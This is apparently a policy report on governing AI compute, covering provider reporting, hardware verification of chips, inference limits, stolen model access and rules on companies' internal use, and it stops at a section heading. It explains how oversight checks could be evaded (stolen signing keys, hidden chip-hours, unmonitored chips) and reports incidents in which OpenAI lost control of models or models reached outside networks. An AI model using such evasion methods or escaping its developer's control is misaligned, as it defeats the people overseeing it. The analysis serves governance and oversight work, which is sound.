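Heim and colleagues define compute providers to include companies that supply their own researchers, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. Under this definition, Google could have to record and report DeepMind's largest jobs in the same way as Anthropic's. Google already has the information because it tracks its compute by project.

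But a company's reports on its own jobs are a weaker check than reports from someone else, because the cloud staff who fill in the form and the researchers who want the run work for the same executives. Checking the customer's identity is also useless when the customer is always Google. Outside auditors could compare the reports with electricity bills and chip inventories, which would make it hard to hide a very large run but wouldn't reveal a smaller one among thousands of others.

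The double role might also deter Google from justified refusals, because a competitor whose model it refused to run on safety grounds would suspect a commercial motive. It would be better for a regulator to decide when a provider must refuse and for the provider to carry out the decision, at least where the provider and customer compete.

When a company's leaders approve a dangerous project on the company's own chips, a provider's records can help a government find out about it, but the provider won't stop it.

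### Barred companies and stolen models

Cloud controls are most likely to work against a barred company that wants to rent thousands of chips abroad. Such a customer is hard to overlook, and most large providers have too much to lose to help it knowingly. The rule closes a route that used to be legal. How well it works will depend on whether suppliers and data centres can identify a customer's real owner, which has been a persistent problem in stopping chip smuggling. The rule can't affect rentals within China from Chinese companies that use domestic chips.

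Some barred customers may also respond by buying smuggled chips. That would weaken US control, because a provider can monitor a rented chip and withdraw it the same day, but can't do either with a smuggled one. This is a good argument for allowing some supervised rentals, which the licence system makes possible. Supporters of a stricter limit can reply that a customer who has already trained a model and copied its weights can still run it elsewhere after losing the rented chips.

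A thief with a stolen model is much harder to catch, because running a copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Three dozen H100s are about a twentieth of the limit in the remote-access rule, and the thief may not be from a country that the rule covers. The method for finding split training runs wouldn't detect the job. The same applies to somebody who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that this is cheap and that their method can't detect it.

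Identity checks on smaller rentals would deter careless criminals and give investigators a name afterwards, but a thief who can steal a model can probably also take over somebody else's cloud account. The checks would also burden a huge number of ordinary customers, since universities and small businesses often rent a few dozen chips.

Providers could also search their storage for stolen models by comparing the hashes of customers' files with a list from the developers. This would catch an exact copy, but changing a single parameter changes the hash, and encrypting the file hides the model until the thief loads it onto the chips.

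## Can hardware and inspections verify how compute is used?

Inspectors can find large data centres and count the chips inside. Finding out what the chips are running is much harder, especially if the owner wants to hide it. A cloud provider's records help only if the provider is honest, and rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's companies. Researchers have therefore proposed building checks into the chips.

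Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms, including these five:

| Mechanism | What it could do | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Show that a chip is within a certain distance of a server | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Expiring licence | Slow or stop a chip unless someone renews its permission | Requires R&D |
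| Signed report | Show which software a chip has run | Requires R&D for large AI jobs |
| FlexHEG enclosure | Record a chip's work and enforce rules on it | Requires R&D |
| Site inspection | Confirm how many chips are in a building | Currently deployable |

"Near-term" means only engineering work remains, while "requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari relied on published sources, so chip companies may have made more progress in private.

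### Checking location by signal delay

In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, which limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

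If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Slow equipment and indirect cables can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer, so a fast reply is much stronger evidence of a chip's location than a slow one.

A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds would rule out a location in China, since the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 km away. Inspectors using a server in Bangkok would need a reply within 8 milliseconds, because the Chinese border is only about 800 km away. An earlier study that Ansari cites estimated that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million in total over several years.

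Someone could try to cheat with a microwave link, which carries signals at about 300 km per millisecond and would extend the 1,000 km limit to 1,500 km. Stealing the key would be a more serious attack, because the check locates the key rather than the chip. A small computer holding a copy of the key could reply from the approved building after the chip had left. Even a genuine reply doesn't show who is using the chip or what for.

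### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The US Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check for exported chips. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the House's bill includes the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

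The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, but it would not have to be part of the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include facility inspections, company statements and location signals. Commerce would choose among them, so the law could lead to anything from extra paperwork to the delay check described above. Negotiators may have changed the details since March.

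Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the act calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones. An owner who knows the date can move chips in or out before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound. Commerce could address it by ordering visits at short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says the company's staff privately told him that they could meet the requirements. Foster wants the act to pass and has nothing in writing from Nvidia. Still, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, supports his account because it lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits.

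On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) to use the software. It said the software covered over 100,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. The requirement should help most with buyers like Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with 50,000 GPUs missing from Nvidia's inspections. A smuggler can leave the software off, so somebody has to follow up when a chip doesn't report. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites.

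### Licences that expire

A chip with an expiring licence would need regular renewals to keep working. The licensing authority would sign each new licence, and a circuit on the chip would check the signature. A licence might allow a fixed number of operations, which the circuit would count down. An allowance of 10²¹ FLOP, for example, would last an H100 about 29 days at 40% utilisation. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down. One scheme from RAND would cut it to 1% of normal performance.

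If the chip had only one such circuit, its owner might find a way around it. A design by the researcher James Petrie would therefore spread thousands of copies across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip can't work without. According to Ansari, each copy would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects the real transistor count would be higher, because the design leaves little room for defences against physical attacks, such as disturbing the voltage while the circuit checks a licence.

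Renewing a chip's licence doesn't reveal how the chip has been used, but the authority can attach conditions to the renewal. If a chip had to pass a location check before each renewal, a smuggled one would soon become almost useless.

### Signed reports

Some chips can already sign a report of the software they have loaded, a process called remote attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is genuine, loads a program into a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read, and signs a record of what it loaded. Cloud companies use this to assure customers that nobody else can read their data.

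A developer might one day use such reports to show a regulator that it had run a safety test and got a certain result, or that a training run had stayed below a compute limit, without revealing the model. The H100 has much of the hardware this requires. But Ansari writes that this protection didn't yet extend to jobs spread over several GPUs, such as frontier training runs, which use thousands.

Reports also identify a program only by its hash, which is of little use to a regulator unless someone the regulator trusts has read the program and worked out what it does.

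### A guard processor in a sealed case

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would put a guard processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. All data going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guard processor, which could count the operations in a training run, record hashes of the training data and refuse work without a valid licence. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and some versions would also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

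Because the guard would have a full account of the chip's work, it could also support claims about what the chip had not done, such as take part in a large training run. This would be very useful to inspectors, who can't otherwise rule out undeclared work.

FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the guard would slow the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms in general would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. A project that began now would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks that between 2032 and 2036, chipmaking may become too dispersed for governments to impose such features through a few manufacturers.

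### Finding data centres

Inspections can start with existing chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe how governments could find them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Their training times in this table assume 8-bit calculations at 50% utilisation.

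| H100s | Power before cooling | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Useful ways to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 3 hours | Satellites, power lines, public reports |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 28 hours | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 12 days | Sales records, interviews, site visits |
| 100 | 130 kilowatts | 4 months | Interviews, sting operations, payments to owners who come forward |
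| 16 | 20 kilowatts | 2 years | The same methods, less reliably |

A large data centre needs substations and transmission lines, and its waste heat is visible in infrared images. Other industries use as much power, so inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had been secretly converted into a data centre. An owner could bury the power lines, but the digging would probably be visible in satellite images. Building permits and applications for grid connections can reveal a data centre before it opens, and the engineers who install the cooling know what kind of site it is.

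Smaller sites are easier to find by tracing their chips. Investigators can take sales records from Nvidia, server makers and distributors, subtract the chips they have already found, and look for the rest. This works less well for smuggled chips, because the last accurate record may name a front company. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but that finding sites with fewer than 100 could become quite difficult.

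Their draft agreement gives countries 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s, but in the paper's own timetable, clusters near that size are not registered until the second year. A government acting in good faith could easily miss the deadline, and its rivals would then have to decide whether it was cheating.

### What inspectors can establish inside

Once inside, inspectors can check the chips' serial numbers against a register, install cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements like these. But researchers tested it on operators who weren't trying to fool it, and no published study shows how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

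Inspectors can learn more by asking the operator to account for all of the chips' time. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator's records cover only 6.5 million, the missing 700,000 chip-hours (less than a tenth of the total) would be enough to hide a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

The operator might also invent a harmless job to fill the gap. To catch this, inspectors could repeat parts of the declared training. The developer would save copies of the model along the way, and inspectors would check that the recorded code and data turned one copy into the next, allowing for small differences in the chips' arithmetic. If a run had 1,000 segments between saved copies and the developer had faked 50, repeating 60 chosen at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of catching at least one. This would take 6% of the original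 compute and require a cluster that both sides trusted. Ansari rates this method as requiring R&D, partly because nobody has shown that it is secure at the scale of a frontier run.

Inspectors could learn a lot about a declared run if they had the code, data and finished model. They could learn far less if the operator refused access to the software, or if the chips were in a building they didn't know about.

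### Two plans for international agreements

Scher and colleagues would use these methods to enforce a halt led by the United States and China. Their draft agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's current threshold, and would ban adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that predates it. Beam's first phase of training would exceed the first limit, and the two-week cybersecurity job from the earlier approval-gate example would exceed the second.

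Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would first have to give officials its code and data. Developers could use only approved training methods, and officials could test the model and order a pause during training. Smaller runs would need no permission, but anyone with more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

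The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after five years of research, a training run that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and need no approval. A compute limit without a research limit would therefore weaken quickly. But research is much harder to inspect than chips, because a new method may fit in a short document.

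Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it in 2025, though they saw no political will to do so. They assumed that existing models weren't obviously capable of doing much to advance AI research. That is harder to assume now that agents at OpenAI do several workdays of research effort for every workday a human does. The plan would let people keep running existing models, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody used them for banned research.

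Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would let frontier development continue under supervision, through four institutions:

- National regulators would require notice of large training runs, then risk assessments and eventually prior approval. They would also audit data centres.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would check that countries' rules met a common standard.
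- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop advanced chips from going to countries without certified rules. It would start with a registry of chips and random audits.
- The US government, its allies and AI companies would carry out frontier training runs together.

One proposal for the audits is to send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about what it was computing.

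Countries that join would get access to chips, which is a strong incentive for those that can't make their own but a weaker one for China, which can. Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing huge, visible clusters, and acknowledges that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case. Algorithms and distributed training have both advanced since 2024, though the largest developers are still building bigger sites.

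### Security holes, surveillance and kill switches

Chip security has a poor record against determined attackers. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's system for protecting programs from a computer's owner. The H100's protections were designed for customers sharing a cloud, and they don't defend the GPU against an owner with laboratory equipment.

Ansari replies that imperfect protection is enough if breaking it costs companies and criminals more than obeying the rules, and if a government that breaks it leaves evidence. A government laboratory might open and alter a few chips, but doing the same to thousands would be very expensive. This is a good answer to physical attacks, but not to a flaw in shared software, which an attacker could exploit on every chip at once. A back door added at the factory could affect a whole production run.

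Verification also raises surveillance concerns, because records of chip use can expose trade secrets and military work. The draft agreement would let inspectors read training code and data under supervision, but not take copies. Sensitive sites could use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign visitors. But any such exception would also give a government somewhere to hide a forbidden project, so the added privacy would weaken verification somewhat.

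Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. They argue that the current course is more dangerous because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument will convince only those who think superintelligence could arrive fairly soon.

Remote shutdown is probably the hardest feature for other countries to accept. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. The complaint may have served China's aim of promoting domestic chips, but a buyer would have good reason to fear a switch controlled by a rival government. Hackers who stole the keys to such a switch could also shut down computers at hospitals or banks.

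Supporters of hardware checks can answer part of this complaint. A location check doesn't need an off switch, and the March version of the Chip Security Act aims to detect diversion. FlexHEG's designers recommend making the guard processor's design open so that buyers can examine it, but buyers would still have to confirm that the chip matched the published design.

Governments could also share control of the switch. The draft agreement would let its council disable chips if inspectors couldn't verify how the owner was using them. But the council would at first include only the United States and China and would act by consensus, so each could veto the shutdown of its own chips. This veto would protect both countries from abuse of the switch, but it would also let either one block a justified shutdown.

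Even perfect verification hardware in new chips wouldn't cover the chips already in use. Nvidia is expected to produce more AI compute in 2026 than had been sold in total by the end of 2025, so older chips will soon make up a minority of the total. But Scher and colleagues argue that the number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run needs 29,000 H100s, which is about 0.15% of the compute sold by the end of 2025.

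Manufacturers could add some features to older chips through software updates, but owners could refuse to install them. Scher and colleagues hope engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, they propose keeping the chips in monitored buildings, or switching them off where monitoring isn't good enough.

### Could a company prove that it followed its own rules?

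A company could use signed reports to show outsiders that its approval gate was working. Outside experts would first read the scheduler's code, record its hash, and get the approvers' public keys from the company. Each time a job ran, a report would show that the scheduler was using the same code and had found two valid signatures. The outsiders wouldn't need to know what the job was.

The company could begin before multi-GPU reports are ready, because an ordinary processor can check signatures, and some can already protect and report on a whole virtual machine. But managers could still run jobs on chips that weren't connected to the scheduler. To rule that out, outsiders would need a full inventory of the company's chips, including rented ones, and reports or inspections that accounted for all of each chip's time.

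A simpler step needs no new hardware. Every day, the company could send an auditor a hash of its approval log instead of a copy. The hash would let the auditor detect later changes to the log without revealing anything about the company's projects. The auditor could then pick a few jobs and ask to see their permissions. These checks wouldn't show that the log was complete when the company sent the hash.

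If an outside approver held one of the signing keys, the chips could block a large run from starting without that approver's signature, so the company couldn't bypass the check by changing the scheduler. Ansari rates this idea as speculative because there is no prototype, and its designers haven't settled questions such as what happens when a key holder doesn't respond.

The outsiders would also learn little from signatures about the quality of the decision. If a chief executive replaced a reluctant approver with a compliant one, every later report would still be valid, though the outsiders would notice the new key.

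## Is inference compute harder to control than training compute?

Whether inference compute is harder to control than training compute depends mainly on who holds the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers and sells access sees every request and can refuse the next one within seconds. Someone with their own copy of the model is harder to stop than a developer planning a large training run, because running a model takes fewer chips and attracts less attention. In both cases, the amount of available compute limits how much work the model can do.

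### Where the compute goes

Approval gates and compute thresholds mainly apply to large training runs, but AI companies use most of their compute for other things. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and $1.8 billion on inference, according to earlier Epoch AI figures. Inference was about a quarter of that total, and by 2025 its share was about half. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts inference at 40% of the total.

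Final training runs are a small part of research compute. Epoch AI found that most research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went to something other than the final runs behind released models. These figures measure spending rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

Companies also run models for their own use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". An accountant could reasonably classify an agent that writes research code as either research or inference, so a limit on either category would need a clear definition.

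### Why inference is harder to spot

In the earlier example of a split training run, each site sent about 200 gigabytes after every step. Agents at different sites only need to exchange text. At 50 tokens per second each and roughly four bytes per token, 7,500 agents produce 1.5 megabytes of text per second in total. Someone could spread them across a hundred cloud accounts without creating unusual traffic, so a search for linked jobs would find little evidence connecting them.

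Inference still needs some fast connections, because the chips that share a copy of a large model have to work together on every token. SemiAnalysis adds that serving agents efficiently requires moving their stored context between servers. But these connections can stay within a few servers or a rack, while a frontier training run links thousands of chips. Some networks, such as Petals, split a single request among computers in different places, according to Ansari.

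Training also ends, and reviewers can then test the model before anyone relies on it. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and an agent can do damage in its first few minutes. A single approval at the start is therefore less useful for inference, which needs continuous monitoring.

Harmful inference can also look like ordinary business. A bank and a criminal group might both run the same model on the same chips, day and night. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how agents' needs for computing speed and memory vary widely with the model and the task, so a provider can't rely on looking for one typical pattern of chip activity.

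### How many agents can a cluster run?

A rough formula is:

agents = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per agent)

An overseas data centre can rent up to about 760 H100s to Chinese companies before the US remote-access rule applies. Utilisation is lower in inference than in training because reading parameters from memory slows the chips down. At an assumed 10% utilisation, 760 H100s deliver about 7.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the chips could generate about 375,000 tokens per second, enough for 7,500 agents at 50 tokens per second each.

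Each of the other rows below changes one assumption:

| Case | Tokens per second | Agents at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s, 100 billion active parameters, 10% utilisation | 375,000 | 7,500 |
| 23.4 billion active parameters, as in Beam | 1.6 million | 32,000 |
| 500 billion active parameters | 75,000 | 1,500 |
| 5% utilisation | 190,000 | 3,800 |
| 20% utilisation | 750,000 | 15,000 |
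| 36 H100s | 18,000 | 360 |

Agents far outnumber the copies of the model in memory. If the model has 2 trillion parameters in total, stored at one byte each, a copy needs at least 25 H100s, and the cluster holds at most 30 copies. Each copy can serve 250 agents because the chips read a parameter once and use it to compute many agents' next tokens.

Tests suggest that 7,500 is optimistic for chips of this age. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measured how many agents a system could serve at a given speed by replaying recorded coding sessions, some with over 100,000 tokens of context. With the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia's GB300 system served 91,507 agents per megawatt of chip power at 20 tokens per second, about 20 times as many as the H200, according to Forkast. If an H200 draws 700 watts, 760 of them would serve about 2,400 agents. Better software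 might raise that figure, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system but not the H200 system.

Newer chips can therefore change the answer more than any row in the table. They also weaken limits based on computing speed, such as the American one. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while its computing speed grew 2.6 times. If the chips under a fixed speed limit improved at the same rate, the limit would allow about 1.8 times as much agent work after a year. Regulators could avoid some of this weakening by using a measure like the one Li proposes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

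The choice of model matters as much worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that it could run about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even a government that knew exactly how many chips a country had would know only very roughly how many agents they could run.

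### What a limit on compute can still do

Compute limits the total amount of work, which users can divide between running more agents and having each agent reason for longer. The 760 H100s in the example produce about 32 billion tokens a day. If each attempt at a hard problem takes 10 million tokens, the user can make 3,200 attempts a day. With a tenth of the chips, the user could make 320 attempts of the same length, or 3,200 attempts of a million tokens each.

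A large developer can run many agents on a small share of its compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. By the formula above, 6% of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could already run about a million agents, though at 50 tokens per second instead of the forecast's 500 words per second.

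Compute also limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. With 36 H100s, a thief could run about 360 agents and would need three weeks to do what the 760-chip cluster does in a day. That may be enough to look for flaws in one company's software or get help with a weapon, but far too little to match the developer's research or serve millions of customers. Restricting the thief's access to chips would reduce the harm, but it probably wouldn't prevent the first serious misuse.

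### Budgets and permissions inside a company

A company can give each project a token budget. An agent running non-stop at 50 tokens per second uses 4.3 million tokens a day, so a daily budget of 430 million tokens is enough for 100 such agents. But the project could also start 2,400 agents at once and use up the day's budget in an hour, before anyone noticed a problem.

A limit on the number of agents working at the same time would prevent that. The count has to include sub-agents, because one session can launch several short-lived helpers, as SemiAnalysis describes. The company needs both this limit and a token budget, since a hundred agents with no token budget can work for months.

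Token budgets should also depend on the model. A token from the model in the example takes about four times as much compute as one from Beam. If the budget counts compute, staff who run short will probably switch to smaller models, much as Epoch AI expects everyday users to do if compute becomes scarce. That may be good for safety if the largest model is also the most dangerous.

Neither limit depends on what a model can do, so unreleased models need separate approval. The approval could specify who may use the model (both people and agents), for which project, and with how many tokens. A system like OpenAI's Control Room could enforce these rules or a waiting period before a new model may help develop another.

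Chip counts alone would be a poor way to find unauthorised agents, because the 760 chips in the example are about 0.04% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Checking each request is more reliable, but it has to be fast. In the 35 seconds that Control Room may take to halt a job, 7,500 agents could produce 13 million tokens.

### Stolen accounts and other limits from outside

Providers of hosted models limit how fast each customer can use them. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests a minute in May 2026, while its Tier 4 allowed up to 4,000, according to Ansari. New customers start with low limits and get higher ones as they spend more.

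Criminals can get around these limits by taking over an established customer's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes how criminals make money from stolen access to cloud services and models. One attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges (Tredger, *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, 2026). Other victims were charged over $100,000 in a day (Sugue, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, 2026).

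The first attacker averaged more than 1,000 requests a minute. A limit of 50 a minute would have allowed only 24,000 requests in eight hours, but the attacker would never have reached a limit of 4,000. Large customers' accounts are therefore the most useful to steal. A spending cap, or an automatic pause when an account's use suddenly jumps, would protect these customers better than a rate limit set for their busiest day.

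Stolen access is also resold. Tredger describes a service that offers unlimited use for around $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. Google believes the service relies on stolen keys. Its customers could avoid the AI provider's identity checks because the accounts belong to honest companies. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that in October 2026 attackers were using an AI agent to take over exposed models, then using those models to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

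These reports show that someone can get a lot of inference without buying a chip or passing a background check. They don't show how common such theft is, because they come from security firms and the trade press, which see the worst cases. An account thief still depends on the provider's servers and loses access when the provider cancels the key, whereas someone who steals the weights keeps the model.

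Providers can also monitor what customers ask for. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though it exempts some approved customers. Reading individual requests is much more intrusive than counting chips, and Ansari compares it to communications surveillance. Monitoring can also miss a harmful project if a user splits it into innocent-looking questions across several accounts.

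Rules on hosted models can restrict who can use the strongest ones. Google requires customers to consent to extra terms before they use certain advanced Claude models on its cloud, and can revoke that access. Governments could add identity checks. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that heavy users may have to go through a cloud provider anyway, but that reasoning doesn't apply to someone who needs only one server.

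| Control | Set by | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | The AI company | A project's total output | A burst of work can use it up quickly |
| Limit on agents | The AI company | How many work at once | Sub-agents may escape the count |
| Approval for unreleased models | The AI company | Who can use the newest models | Executives can overrule it |
| Account limits | The provider | Each customer's speed | Stolen or multiple accounts |
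| Monitoring of requests | The provider | Harmful uses | Divided tasks, privacy |
| Rules on hosted models | The provider or a government | Which customers get a model | No effect on downloaded copies |

### Twenty ways to govern inference

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers twenty such mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates their readiness based on public documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

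| Readiness | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Token counts, account identity, rate limits, output filters, suspension |
| Near-term | 2 | Signed reports that a model ran in a protected part of a chip |
| Requires R&D | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the power used by each request |

This looks much better than the hardware mechanisms in Ansari's earlier paper, but "currently deployable" means only that a major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could trust the result. For example, providers report their models' safety test results, but outsiders can't confirm from the report that the provider tested the model it now sells.

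Ansari therefore also rates each mechanism against different opponents. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, six against a better-equipped user, and three against a state.

None of the 20 controls is adequate against a state that runs models on its own servers. Ansari rates 17 of them inadequate, because the state can switch off the filters and falsify the logs, and gives the other three, including rate limits, a partial rating. That seems generous for rate limits, which restrict a state only while it buys access from someone else.

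The taxonomy also considers people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Retraining can remove refusals that the model learned in training, but not an account limit or a separate filter on the provider's servers. Providers can therefore let customers modify a model somewhat and still control its use, as long as they keep the weights themselves.

The ratings involve considerable judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms for readiness, gave the same rating on five, and differed by one step on the other two. But the main gap doesn't depend on borderline ratings, since almost every mechanism needs an honest company to operate it.

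### Open-weight models on owned hardware

No provider can withdraw an open-weight model from somebody who has downloaded it and owns the chips to run it. The developer can delete the original file, and cloud companies can close accounts that use the model, but the owner's copy will still work because it needs no account or internet connection. If officials knew who the owner was, a court could order the owner to delete the copy, but it couldn't easily confirm that no others existed.

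The owner can train away safeguards inside the model with very little compute, so only the hardware is left to control. Police can seize servers they find, and expiring chip licences might one day help.

Compute controls are therefore least able to stop the last of the five routes, harmful work that needs little compute. A single server with eight H100s has enough memory for a model of Beam's size. At 10% utilisation it could run about 340 agents, though probably fewer because only 140 gigabytes of memory would be left for their context. Even the draft treaty to halt advanced AI development would require registration only above 16 H100s. Suitable chips are also widely distributed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had only about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

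Lowering that limit to a single server would cover a huge number of harmless owners. Compute controls could still stop a dangerous user from scaling up to thousands of agents. The developer has the best chance of preventing harm that a few dozen agents can do, by testing the model before publishing the weights and keeping it on its own servers if the tests go badly.

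## Can the law limit how an AI company uses its own compute?

Governments could limit how a company uses its own compute, but so far they have mostly left that to the company. Most rules apply when a company releases a model or when someone sells it chips. A company that already has enough chips can use an unreleased model for almost anything, including building the next one, with little outside scrutiny. A California bill introduced in December 2026 would cap the share of compute that the largest developers can use for AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research.

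### What current rules say about internal use

A model can be more dangerous inside a company than after its release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally that comply with any request. An internal research agent may also be able to change the company's code and start training runs. Outsiders get few warning signs because there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers to test the model.

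The Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026 came from this kind of internal work. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its testing properly. OpenAI has acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Existing law can therefore apply to a company's internal work, but in this case the state sued only after the break-in.

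Kwon and Casper compared the main rules and proposals as they stood in January 2026:

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What officials receive | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it is extensive | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, incident reports within 15 days | No definition of "extensively" and no independent check |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if it is extensive | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, a register of developers | The same gaps, and the law applies only in New York |
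| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, once a company puts a system into service for its own use | A general safety framework, reports of serious incidents | No detailed report on a model until it reaches the market |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | No enforcement before release | Code, data and model weights on request | Officials have to know which company to ask |

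SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, according to the National Law Review. A company's responsibility therefore begins before it releases a model. But the company sends officials only summaries of its risk assessments, without the test results behind them.

The EU's code of practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. A developer has to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the developer decides which changes are material. The Act also exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper consider that exemption narrow, but a company could argue that an agent built only for AI research qualifies.

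Quarterly reporting is also slow compared with how companies work. Engineers can retrain an internal model, connect it to other systems and give it new permissions many times between two reports, and SB 53 doesn't specify which of those changes require an update. Officials also can't ask about a system unless they know it exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work at the plant and can see its monitoring data as it comes in.

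### What SB 27 would do

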